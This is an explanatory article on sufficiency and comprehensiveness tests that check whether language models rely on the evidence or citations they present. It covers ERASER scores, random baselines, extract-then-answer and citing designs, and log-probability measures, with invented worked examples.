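# Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for evidence selected by language models

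## What the two tests ask and how the original scores are computed

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests check whether a language model relied on the evidence shown with its answer. The model receives a question and some documents and gives an answer, which is shown with an *evidence selection*, the sentences or passages presented as its basis. A tester then edits the documents and runs the model again. The selection is *sufficient* if the model still gives the same answer when its input holds only the selected evidence. It is *comprehensive* if the model no longer gives that answer when the selected evidence is removed, which means the remaining text was not enough to produce it. Researchers designed both tests for text classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few classes, and later applied them to large language models that answer in sentences.

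Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and their *prior knowledge*, meaning what they can answer from their weights without any document, ends where their training data ends. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches passages and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. Such systems show their evidence by pointing from the answer back to a passage, so that readers can check the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on these systems and found several names for this aim. Of the papers, 75% write of citing evidence, 62% of attributing and 13% of quoting. Most point to coarse evidence, with about 43% pointing to whole documents and 40% to paragraphs, against 12% for sentences and 2% for tokens (words or pieces of words). This matters for testing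 because removing a paragraph removes much more than the one sentence that may have affected the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker a promise about provenance. A reader can take that promise to mean that the passage supports the sentence, or that the model got the sentence from the passage. The reader can check only the first of these by reading the passage.

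### Plausible and faithful evidence

The standard names for the two properties are *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopts earlier definitions, under which an explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Selected evidence is therefore plausible when it looks to a person like good support, whether or not the model used it, and faithful when the model relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge is worse off with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the forecast than with a visibly poor one.

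*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the difference is hard to see from a model's output. Someone asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites document 2, any reader can catch the error. If it cites document 1, it may have taken the answer from there, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited the document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The output is the same either way. They define a citation as faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it, which only an experiment on the model can establish.

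Their definition makes support a part of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's broader usage, which does not, fits the two tests better. Under the broader usage, a selection that points to a passage the model relied on is faithful even if the passage does not support the answer at all. Neither test checks whether the evidence or the answer is true.

In an example from Khan and Bhuyan, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage on Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the cartoon summary. Across three datasets drawn from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 145 of 1,123 sentences, about 13%. This is good evidence that citations sometimes depend on a passage's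 wording rather than its content. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, since "Heath Ledger" may have come from the Ledger passage both times or from the model's weights.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such cases cannot be settled by asking people which evidence looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They reject comparison with evidence marked by human annotators for the same reason, since it records what a person would have used. Showing that users work better with the explanations does not settle the matter either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

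The limited measurements available are consistent with the principle. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured the overlap between the words selected by two standard explanation methods and the words marked by human annotators, then correlated that overlap with its own faithfulness score. For three models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation, below roughly 0.14, but would have detected a strong one.

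Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all faithfulness measures as proxies, each with its own assumptions and with results that can vary across tasks and models. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two such proxies. Jacovi and Goldberg describe them as a formal generalization of earlier erasure tests, which deleted the parts of an input that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's decision changed.

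### Two questions, and why one is not enough

The sufficiency test checks whether the model would still give the same answer with only the selected evidence, and the comprehensiveness test checks whether it would do so with everything except that evidence. Researchers arrived at these two questions in different ways.

The idea of removing evidence came first, as a training method. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the phrases in a film review that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. They called these phrases *rationales*, a word that much of the later literature uses for any evidence selection. They made contrast copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies,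 by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The method took the annotators' phrases as given and fitted the classifier to them. The later comprehensiveness test also assumes that a model should be less sure once its evidence is gone, but it keeps the model fixed and evaluates the phrases. Zaidan and colleagues also warned that deletion leaves ungrammatical sentences, on which software may behave strangely. This is an early form of the main objection to both tests, that an answer may change because the edited input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

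The pairing of the two conditions comes from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They worked on systems with two parts, one that picks words from a text and one that predicts a label from those words alone, and they laid down three conditions for a good selection:

- *Sufficiency*: the selected words predict the label as well as the full text does.
- *Comprehensiveness*: the words left over predict the label worse than the selected words do, by at least a fixed margin. Yu and colleagues measure this by entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label.
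- *Compactness*: the selection is short, and its words stand together and not scattered about.

A selection can be sufficient and still explain nothing, as one of their toy examples shows. Suppose a system must label reviews as negative or positive, and the component that selects words can already determine the label. It selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The component that predicts the label then only has to learn which position goes with which label, and it makes no errors. The selection is sufficient and as short as possible, but it fails the comprehensiveness condition because all the words that reveal the sentiment are still in the unselected text.

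A selection can also be sufficient and sensible without being comprehensive. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) give the example of the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages. One sentence in the document states that she married four times, and the next states that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence supports the claim, so a model can answer from the selected sentence alone and can still answer from the other when the selected one is removed. A low comprehensiveness score here reflects *redundant evidence*, content that also appears elsewhere in the input, and does not show that the model ignored the selected sentence. Glockner and colleagues therefore judged their own selections by sufficiency.

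### The ERASER scores

The formulas in general use come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that put seven existing datasets into one format. In each dataset, a model must classify a text, and human annotators have marked the supporting snippets. *ERASER* measures plausibility by agreement with the human marks and proposes two differences in probability to measure faithfulness.

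Write x for the full input and r for the selected evidence. Run the model on x and note the class that it predicts. Then let m(·) stand for the probability that the model gives to *that same class* on whatever input stands in the brackets. The scores are:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

To compute each score, the tester runs the model on the full input and on the edited input, then takes the difference between the two probabilities for one class. That class is the one the model predicted on the full input, so the scores apply to wrong answers as well as right ones. The tester uses the probability of this class even if the model predicts a different one on the edited input. This is simple with a classifier, which has a short list of classes, but free-text answers have no such list and need other measures.

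A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model lost confidence when the evidence was removed, but a low sufficiency score is good because it means the model lost little confidence when given only the evidence. This causes a lot of confusion, since the name "sufficiency" suggests that a higher score is better. Some later measures do reverse the scale. Basu and Chakraborty, for instance, score the share of the prediction that remains, so a score of 1 is a full pass.

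Both scores can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident in its answer after the evidence is removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if that evidence was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency is less troubling, since the model will be more confident with the evidence alone than with the full input when the rest of the text supports another answer. Neither score can exceed m(x), so a model that gave its answer a probability of 0.40 cannot score more than 0.40 on comprehensiveness, even if it depended completely on the evidence.

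### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A model is asked where the founder of the Halden Museum was born and is given five passages. Passage A gives the founder's name, passage B gives her birthplace, Lund, and passage C repeats her name. Passages D and E are irrelevant. The model answers "Lund", and the selected evidence is passages A and B. The tester runs the model on four inputs and records the probability of "Lund" each time.

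| Passages in the input | Probability of "Lund" (invented) |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.90 |
| A and B only | 0.84 |
| C, D and E only | 0.15 |
| None | 0.05 |

The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Both scores are good because passages A and B alone support the answer almost as well as the full set does, and the remaining passages give it little support.

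The last row enters neither formula, but it is worth the extra run because it measures the model's prior knowledge. With no passage at all, the model gives "Lund" a probability of 0.05. The documents therefore account for at most 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the selection keeps (0.84 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 93%, of what they contribute. Basu and Chakraborty use this normalization. If the founder had been famous, the model might have answered "Lund" confidently from its weights, and comprehensiveness would then have been small regardless of how the model used A and B.

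In the same example, a selector that marked all five passages would score 0 on sufficiency and 0.85 on comprehensiveness, better on both than the careful choice of A and B. Yu and colleagues included a compactness condition to prevent this, but the two ERASER formulas have no equivalent. A tester who compares systems must therefore hold the length of the selection fixed or report it beside the scores.

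The scores also treat the selection as one block, so they don't divide the credit between A and B. The same 0.06 and 0.75 could arise if passage B accounted for nearly all of the effect. Removing one passage at a time doesn't solve this here, because it assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in tests of this kind and do not endorse it. It doesn't hold for passages A and B, since the birthplace in B answers the question only because A connects that woman with the museum.

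*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a paper on training language agents to search for evidence, includes an example closely similar to the Halden case. One passage names the founder of the Cedar Museum, and another says she was born in Bellhaven. When the birthplace passage was removed, one agent still answered "Bellhaven", while another replied that the evidence identified the founder but did not give her birthplace. The paper uses the example as an illustration and makes no claim about how often either response occurs.

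### Averaging over a ranking

In the Halden case, the selector either includes or excludes each passage as a whole. Many explanation methods instead give every token an importance score, so someone must decide how many of the top-scoring tokens to select. The simpler of ERASER's two approaches selects them up to the average length of the human-marked evidence in that dataset, then applies the formulas once.

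The other approach uses several cutoffs instead of one. With the tokens ranked by importance, it computes the score separately for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, then averages the results. DeYoung and colleagues call this average the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. A method scores better if it ranks the decisive tokens at the very top, because they then count at all five cutoffs.

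The formula printed in ERASER for the average sums from k = 0 to the number of bins and divides by that number plus one, so five bins give six terms. ERASER does not explain the k = 0 term. If it stands for an empty selection, it adds nothing to the comprehensiveness sum, which lowers every comprehensiveness score by a sixth, and it adds the whole drop from the full input to an empty one to the sufficiency sum. Scores from two implementations are comparable only if both treat this term the same way.

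Text length also affects the score. Texts in e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, average 16 tokens, so 1% of an average text is less than one token and 10% is between one and two. Much of an averaged sufficiency score on e-SNLI therefore measures how a model performs when given almost no text, and even an excellent ranking will look poor.

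### Early results, and the need for a random baseline

DeYoung and colleagues tried three ways of scoring tokens. One used the model's attention weights, another used gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes at each token), and the third used LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. They compared these with a baseline that ranked tokens at random, averaged over ten runs. The table gives their AOPC scores for LIME and the random baseline.

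| Dataset and task | Average tokens | Comprehensiveness: LIME / random (higher is better) | Sufficiency: LIME / random (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome in a trial? | 4,761 | 0.006 / −0.001 | −0.128 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.028 / 0.000 | −0.154 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews: positive or negative? | 774 | 0.187 / 0.058 | 0.093 / 0.330 |
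| FEVER: does a document support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.212 / 0.034 | 0.014 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC: is this answer to a question true? | 303 | 0.213 / 0.029 | −0.079 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E: multiple-choice common sense | 28 | 0.223 / 0.072 | 0.143 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | 0.437 / 0.081 | 0.389 / 0.487 |

The classifiers behind these numbers used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by present standards, except on the two datasets with the longest texts, where they used even older word vectors. The numbers can't be used to predict how a current model will score, but they are still the clearest demonstration that a raw score means little by itself.

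On e-SNLI, LIME found words that mattered to the model. Its sufficiency score was 0.389, meaning the model's confidence fell by that much when it had only the selected words, but with the same number of random words it fell by 0.487. LIME's comprehensiveness score of 0.437, against 0.081 for random words, confirms the finding. Attention scored 0.583 for sufficiency on the same dataset, which is worse than chance. On FEVER, attention had a good sufficiency score of 0.122, but the random order scored the same, so the choice of evidence did not contribute to the result. The claim alone may often have been enough for the classifier, or any scattering of words may have been. The random order shows how much of a score comes from the model, the dataset and the amount of text removed.

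LIME's lead calls for some caution. LIME finds important words by altering the text and recording how the output changes, which is very nearly what the two scores measure, so it would be surprising if it scored badly.

The benchmark also gives an early example of evidence that is plausible without being faithful. On BoolQ, attention agreed with the human marks far better than chance did (0.525 against 0.074, where 1 is perfect agreement), but removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.010, compared with 0.000 for random words. DeYoung and colleagues took their results as a sign that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations. The BoolQ result supports this less than it appears to, because the classifier did poorly at its task (an F1 score of 0.471) and made few sound predictions to explain.

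Scores for large models still need to be compared with a random baseline. Basu and Chakraborty applied ERASER-style scores to ten large commercial and open models on six tasks, removing or keeping steps of the models' written reasoning. They counted a raw score above 0.5 as a pass and compared it with the *win rate*, the share of random selections of equal size that the chosen one beat. The two results disagreed in 53 of 120 combinations, and in 49 of those the selection passed on its raw score but failed the comparison with chance. On one common-sense task, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because removing almost any steps wrecked its answer. ERASER reports results for a random order on every dataset, so Basu and Chakraborty are unfair to write as though it gave no way to see this problem. However, it does not test whether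 the difference from chance is larger than noise.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) builds on the same comparison, using random importance scores to judge the measures themselves. A good measure should usually rank a real explanation above a random one. Comparisons between models need a further correction. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the lowest and highest averages any ranking could achieve vary by model and input. A comprehensiveness score of 0.3 may therefore be close to the maximum for one model and mediocre for another, so the paper rescales each score to the range achievable for that model and input.

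A random baseline is harder to set up with passages than with tokens. In the Halden example, five passages make ten possible pairs, and seven of these contain A or B. A random pair would therefore usually include some of the evidence being tested, and the baseline would score higher than chance should. To measure the effect of editing alone, the tester should draw one of the three pairs that avoid the selection (C and D, C and E, D and E), remove it, and check whether the model still answers "Lund". An edit of the same size and kind, applied to text that was not selected, is a *control edit*.

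## Choosing which stage of the pipeline to test

The ERASER formulas refer to one model, m, that reads an input and returns a probability. Many systems that answer from documents have two stages, a *selector* that picks the evidence and an *answerer* that produces the answer, so the tester has to decide what m stands for. If m is the whole system, the selector runs again on each edited input. If m is only the answerer, the tester edits the text after the selector has finished. Depending on this choice, the test may be uninformative because no system could fail it.

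Systems differ mainly in what the answerer reads. In an *extract-then-answer* system, the answerer reads only the text the selector passes on. In *Selection-Inference*, the two stages alternate, and each new conclusion is added to the text for the next turn. A *citing model* reads all the documents and names its sources as it writes.

### Extract-then-answer

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built a system of this kind, FRESH, for classifying texts. They trained one classifier on full texts and used it only to score each token's importance. A simple rule then selected an extract from each text, such as the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. They trained and ran a second classifier only on these extracts. General-purpose models can now select the extracts. In *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a project on question answering for research,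 models such as GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6 35B receive a question and a retrieved passage and must return the relevant spans word for word.

Let s(x) be the text that the selector picks from the full input x, and let a(·) be the probability that the answerer gives to the original answer. The selected evidence is r = s(x), so the system's probability on the full input is already a(r). The sufficiency test gives the answerer r and nothing else:

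sufficiency = a(r) − a(r) = 0

The sufficiency score is perfect for any selection, even a random one, because the answerer's original input was the selection itself. DeYoung and colleagues call such models "inherently faithful", so they reported task performance and agreement with human marks but no faithfulness scores. One of their results shows how little a perfect score would have meant. On the MultiRC reading questions, they trained a selector and an answerer together without human-marked evidence. The selections had an agreement of 0.000 with the human marks, which they attribute to a breakdown in training. The system still reached an F1 score of 0.648, close to the 0.655 of a model that read the whole text. Its sufficiency score would have been a perfect 0, like that of every other system of this design.

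Running the whole system on r does not fix the test, because the selector then selects from its own selection and the score becomes a(r) − a(s(r)). A selector that always keeps 20% of the tokens would keep 20% of 20%, or 4% of the original text, so a bad score could result from its length rule alone.

All this requires a strict separation between the stages. As Jain and colleagues explain, a language model's internal representation of a word can carry information from every other word in the text, so the selector must pass on the selected words, not its representations of them, and the answerer must process those words from scratch. A developer can break this separation without noticing by asking one model to quote its evidence and then answer in the same conversation. The documents are still in the input when the model answers, so it is a citing model, and the sufficiency test is informative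 again.

Strict separation guarantees that no unselected text reached the answerer, but the answer may still have come from prior knowledge rather than the selected text. It also doesn't guarantee comprehensiveness, because the selector may have left equally good evidence behind.

### What remains testable in a strict system

The tester can edit the selection between the two stages, for instance by deleting one selected passage or changing a name in it. If the answer changes accordingly, the answerer relied on that passage. If it stays the same, either the rest of the selection was enough or the answerer did not need the documents.

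Another test deletes the selection from the original text and runs the selector again on what remains. If the system gives a different answer, the selector found no adequate replacement, although one may exist. If the answer is the same, the remaining text may contain redundant evidence, or the model may be relying on prior knowledge. Running the system with no passages helps distinguish the two. The selector must be allowed to return nothing, or it will always make a second selection, even when no evidence remains. The *ACL-Verbatim* benchmark allows for empty selections, since 53 of its 100 question-passage pairs contain nothing to extract.

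*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a stronger version of this check, which Yu, Chang and colleagues built into training. They trained an extra model to predict the label from the words outside the selection, and trained the selector to make that model fail. The extra model learns to use any evidence the selector leaves out, whereas a selector that missed evidence on its first run may miss it again on the second.

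The tester can also give the same answerer the full text and compute a(x) − a(r), which measures what is lost when the selector cuts the text. But an answerer such as the one in FRESH was trained only on extracts, so a full document is unlike its training data. Glockner and colleagues instead compared their model with a separately trained classifier that reads the full text. Their model makes a prediction from each sentence, paired with the claim or question, and keeps the most confident prediction. The sentence that produced it is the evidence, so sufficiency is again perfect by construction. Without training on human-marked evidence, the model was right on 90.1% of the FEVER claims, against 90.2% for the full-text classifier. On film reviews it was right only 60.6% of the time, against 90.1%, mainly because a review often contains evidence for both labels. The comparison shows how much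 useful information the selections keep, but not which sentences the full-text classifier relied on.

None of these tests explains why the selector made its choice. Jain and colleagues allow any importance scores, faithful or not, and claim only that the extract is faithful with respect to the second classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, warn of a "dominant selector", which bases its decision on one part of the text and sends the answerer another. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could decide on a negative label because of the word "Iran" and send the answerer "disappointed", which would lead to the same label. To investigate this, the tester has to treat the selection as the output, delete "Iran" from the review,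 and check whether the selector still picks "disappointed".

Testing the stages separately also shows developers which one to repair. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions across languages, notes that a better answerer cannot undo the selector's errors. Its best pipeline scored 51.62 on answers alone but 40.49 on a joint measure of answers and supporting sentences.

### Selection-Inference

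*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) divides reasoning into short steps, each with one selection and one inference. One of its examples asks what colour Greg is. The selector reads the question and a list of facts, and picks the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white. The answerer receives these two facts without the question and writes that lions are often white. This conclusion joins the list. In the next step, the selector picks it together with the fact that Greg is a lion, and the answerer concludes that Greg is white. After a fixed number of steps, the last conclusion is the answer. The selector cannot invent facts because the language model only scores each fact in the list, and the program takes the one with the highest score.

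Withholding the question makes it much harder for the answerer to rely on prior knowledge, unless the selected facts give the question away. The restriction did not reduce accuracy. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% with this design, compared with 41.32% when it wrote out all its reasoning in one pass.

Each inference step is a small extract-then-answer system, so the sufficiency test is again trivial on a single step. The test is informative on the whole chain because the selector reads the full list of facts at every step. The tester can keep only the original facts that the chain used and rerun the chain from the start. If the answer changes, the other facts had been influencing the selector's choices.

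Removing evidence is harder. If the tester deletes the fact that Brian is white after the first step, the system can still answer "white", because the conclusion about lions is still in the list and makes the deleted fact redundant. The tester must delete the fact from the starting list and rerun every step. Changing a conclusion halfway through is a different test. Creswell and colleagues suggest that a person could correct a faulty inference and rerun the later steps. A tester can instead insert a deliberate error, such as "lions are often green", rerun the later steps, and check whether the system answers that Greg is green.

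Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tested the whole of an extended version of the system, which checks whether each new conclusion answers the question and returns "Unknown" if none does. When they replaced the facts for a science question with facts from another question, the system was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% with the proper facts. Two models that produced a proof and then an answer, without this separation, were still right 30.0% and 23.0% of the time with the wrong facts. Creswell and Shanahan take the difference as evidence that those models depended more on their weights. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their sample question has four options. If that is typical, guessing would score about 25%, and the extended system could avoid guessing by returning "Unknown".

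### A citing model, and the Halden example in two designs

A citing model reads every passage before it answers, so it can pass or fail either test. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) applies both tests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training it to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered each question and cited some of the documents. It then answered again with the cited documents removed, and once more with only the cited documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 46.9% of the original answers matched the reference answer. The figure was 47.3% with only the cited documents and 20.4% without them. The analysis has no separate control edit. Keeping only the cited documents partly serves as one, because it removes all the uncited documents and accuracy doesn't fall, but the two edits may remove different amounts of text.

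The Halden example shows how the design affects what a score means. In the earlier version, a citing model read passages A to E, answered "Lund", and cited A and B as evidence. Now suppose a selector picks A and B first and passes only those to the same model. The numbers are again invented.

| Run | Citing model | Extract-then-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Reads A to E: 0.90 | Answerer reads A and B: 0.84 |
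| A and B only | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency score | 0.06 | 0 |
| A and B removed from the documents | Reads C, D and E: 0.15 | Selector picks C: 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness score | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The sufficiency score of 0.06 shows that the citing model mostly did not rely on C, D or E, although it could have. The other system scores 0 because of its design. The tester can still recover the difference of 0.06 for that system by giving the answerer all five passages, but it then measures how much the answerer lost because the selector left passages out. The comprehensiveness scores are almost equal, but the 0.74 depends on two stages, since the selector found nothing better than C and the answerer could do little with it.

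### Keeping the selection fixed or selecting again

Suppose the Halden documents include a sixth passage, F, which directly states that the museum's founder was born in Lund. The selector still picks A and B. If the tester deletes them after selection but before answering, the answerer has no evidence and the probability of "Lund" falls from 0.84 to 0.05, giving a comprehensiveness score of 0.79. If the tester deletes them from the documents and runs the selector again, it picks F, and the probability might rise to 0.88, which would give a score of −0.04.

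Both scores are correct, because the answer in the original run depended on A and B, but the system would have given the same answer without them. A tester who wants to know whether a particular answer relied on its evidence should keep the selection fixed. Someone deciding whether to drop an unreliable source from a collection should let the selector run again, since it will have to select without that source once it is gone.

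*Rethinking the Reranker* keeps the set of cited documents fixed after the first run and ignores new citations in later runs. *RCER* (2026) applies the same principle to parts of a pipeline. Its system gathers passages over several rounds, selects five, writes an analysis of how they fit together, and then answers. To measure the value of the analysis, the experimenters removed it and kept the same five passages in the same order. In a second run, they again removed the analysis and replaced the selected passages with the first five gathered. These two runs differ only in the passages and their order, so comparing them isolates the selector's contribution. Comparing the second run with the full system would mix the effects of the selector and the analysis.

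### The system's own answer or the correct one

The tester must also choose which answer to measure changes against. ERASER and *SAE-Audit* (2026) both use the system's own answer, right or wrong. In *SAE-Audit*, language models forecast the results of clinical trials and quote up to five pieces of evidence from the trial protocol. To test comprehensiveness, the experimenters removed the quoted passages, measured how far each forecast moved, and divided this by the movement after removing random passages of the same number and length. To test sufficiency, they kept only the quoted or random passages and inverted the ratio, so a ratio above 1 is good in both tests. For forecasts of how many patients a trial would enrol, the ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. Both measures use absolute differences, so the direction of the change needs a separate check.

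Scoring a reading model's answers against the correct answers tests the evidence and uses the model only as an instrument. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating questions to evaluate search systems, defines sufficiency as the share of questions that a reading model answers correctly from the marked evidence alone. On TechQA, a set of questions written by people, that share was 61%. The score alone doesn't show whether the model missed the other 39% because of the evidence or because of its own errors.

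*Rethinking the Reranker* also scores its Natural Questions results against the correct answer, which limits what they show about reliance. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 20.4% without the cited documents, so at least 57% of the right answers became wrong, either because they depended on those documents or because of the edit itself. The 53.1% of answers that were wrong from the start could change to other wrong answers without affecting the score. Accuracy with only the cited documents was almost unchanged, but some answers may have become right while others became wrong.

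Keeping only the questions that the system answered correctly looks like a solution, but it changes the population. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived the size of the resulting error. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit. The score on correct answers exceeds the score on all answers by

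gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive when the system is more likely to respond properly on questions it gets right. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and responds properly to the edit on 48 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. It scores 80% on the correct answers and 68% on all 100, a gap of 12 points. Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 points for the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks, where they edited the model's written reasoning. Part of the gap came from harder tasks, on which the model was both less accurate and less responsive. The gap may differ in size for evidence from documents, but the formula applies to any such filter. To measure reliance, a tester should therefore use the system's own answers to all the questions and report accuracy separately.

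In the table below, a test passes when the answer behaves as it should if the system relied on the evidence.

| Design | Edit | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-then-answer | Give the answerer only the selection | Nothing, since the input is the same | The stages are not separate, or answers vary from run to run |
| Extract-then-answer | Delete or change selected text between the stages | The answer changes: the answerer relied on that text | Other selected text or prior knowledge was enough |
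| Extract-then-answer | Delete the selection and run the selector again | The answer changes: the selector found no adequate replacement | Redundant evidence, or an answerer that needs none |
| Extract-then-answer | Give the same answerer the full text | The answer stays: the cut lost nothing that mattered to it | The selection left out something relevant, or full texts are unfamiliar to the answerer |
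| Selection-Inference | Keep only the original facts used and rerun every step | The answer stays: those facts were enough for the whole chain | Other facts influenced the selector |
| Selection-Inference | Delete an original fact and rerun every step | The answer changes: the system needed that fact | The system reached the answer by another route |
| Selection-Inference | Change a conclusion and rerun the later steps | The answer follows the change: later steps used the conclusion | Later steps did not depend on it |
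| Citing model | Keep only the cited passages | The answer stays: they were enough for it | The model also used other passages, or the edit itself changed the answer |
| Citing model | Remove the cited passages | The answer changes, but not after a control edit: it depended on them | Redundant evidence, prior knowledge, or citations that were not the basis of the answer |

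## Measuring whether the answer changed

The ERASER scores depend on the probability of a class, but free-text answers have no classes. "Lund", "She was born in Lund" and "The founder came from Lund, in Sweden" all give the same answer, but the model assigns each wording its own probability. A tester can measure the probability of the original response after the edit, or let the model answer again and compare the two texts.

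### The probability of the original response

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. To score an earlier response, the tester gives the model the edited documents, the question and then that response, and records the probability of each response token given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. The model generates nothing new, so each input takes only one pass.

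Write C for all the documents, E for the selected evidence, Q for the question and R for the original response. The two tests become:

removal drop = ln p(R | C, Q) − ln p(R | C without E, Q)

isolation loss = ln p(R | C, Q) − ln p(R | E, Q)

The removal drop measures comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better, and the isolation loss measures sufficiency on the same scale, where lower is better. In the Halden example, where "Lund" is the whole response, the removal drop is ln(0.90/0.15) = 1.79 and the isolation loss is ln(0.90/0.84) = 0.07. Removing the evidence made the answer six times less probable, while removing everything else hardly affected it. For comparison, a drop of 0.69 means that the probability halved, and removing all five passages would give a drop of 2.89.

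Logarithms matter because a long response is improbable even when the model is sure of its content. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000014, and ERASER's comprehensiveness score could never exceed that. However, with logarithms, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45, so plain probabilities are also worth reporting for short answers.

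This measure detects a drop in the model's confidence even when its answer would stay the same, and it has almost no run-to-run noise because the model scores the same text under both inputs. Its main weakness is that it depends on the exact wording. If an edit makes the model more likely to write "She came from Lund", the probability of "She was born in Lund" falls, although the answer is the same. Citation numbers cause a similar problem. If the response cites passage 4 and the edit leaves only two passages, renumbered 1 and 2, the probability falls for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The tester should keep the original numbers or leave the citation tokens out of the sum.

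When a response is long, it is better to score only the words that carry the answer, given the response up to that point, than to score the whole response. Suppose the answer, "Lund", appears in a response of 60 tokens and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.15, a loss of 1.79 in log-probability. If each of the other 59 tokens loses 0.03 merely because the input looks different, those losses add up to 1.77, about as much as the loss on "Lund". Some methods average over the length of the response, which reduces the loss on "Lund" to 0.03 per token and makes it easy to overlook. The scored words should be the first ones that reveal the answer, since a model can copy any later mention from its own response.

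### Comparing the old answer with a new one

If the model answers again, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. Exact match is easy to compute and works for short, standardized answers, but it treats "Lund" and "Lund, Sweden" as different. Token overlap, usually an F1 score over shared words, can be worse because it can score different answers higher than equivalent ones. "The founder was born in Lund" and "The founder was born in Malmö" share five of six words and score 0.83, while the first sentence and the single word "Lund" score 0.29.

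Softer measures compare meaning. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, used several to find which parts of an input mattered, including the similarity of sentence embeddings, a model that judges whether one text entails the other, and BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vector representations. On a small summarization model, they ranked parts of the input with one measure and checked the ranking with another. Rankings based on log-probability did well on every check, so they recommend using log-probability wherever it is available. Among the measures that need only text, BERTScore came closest to it. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model had worked. The survey measured perception, as they acknowledge, so it is evidence about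 plausibility. The models are also old and small, and the order of the measures may differ on current ones.

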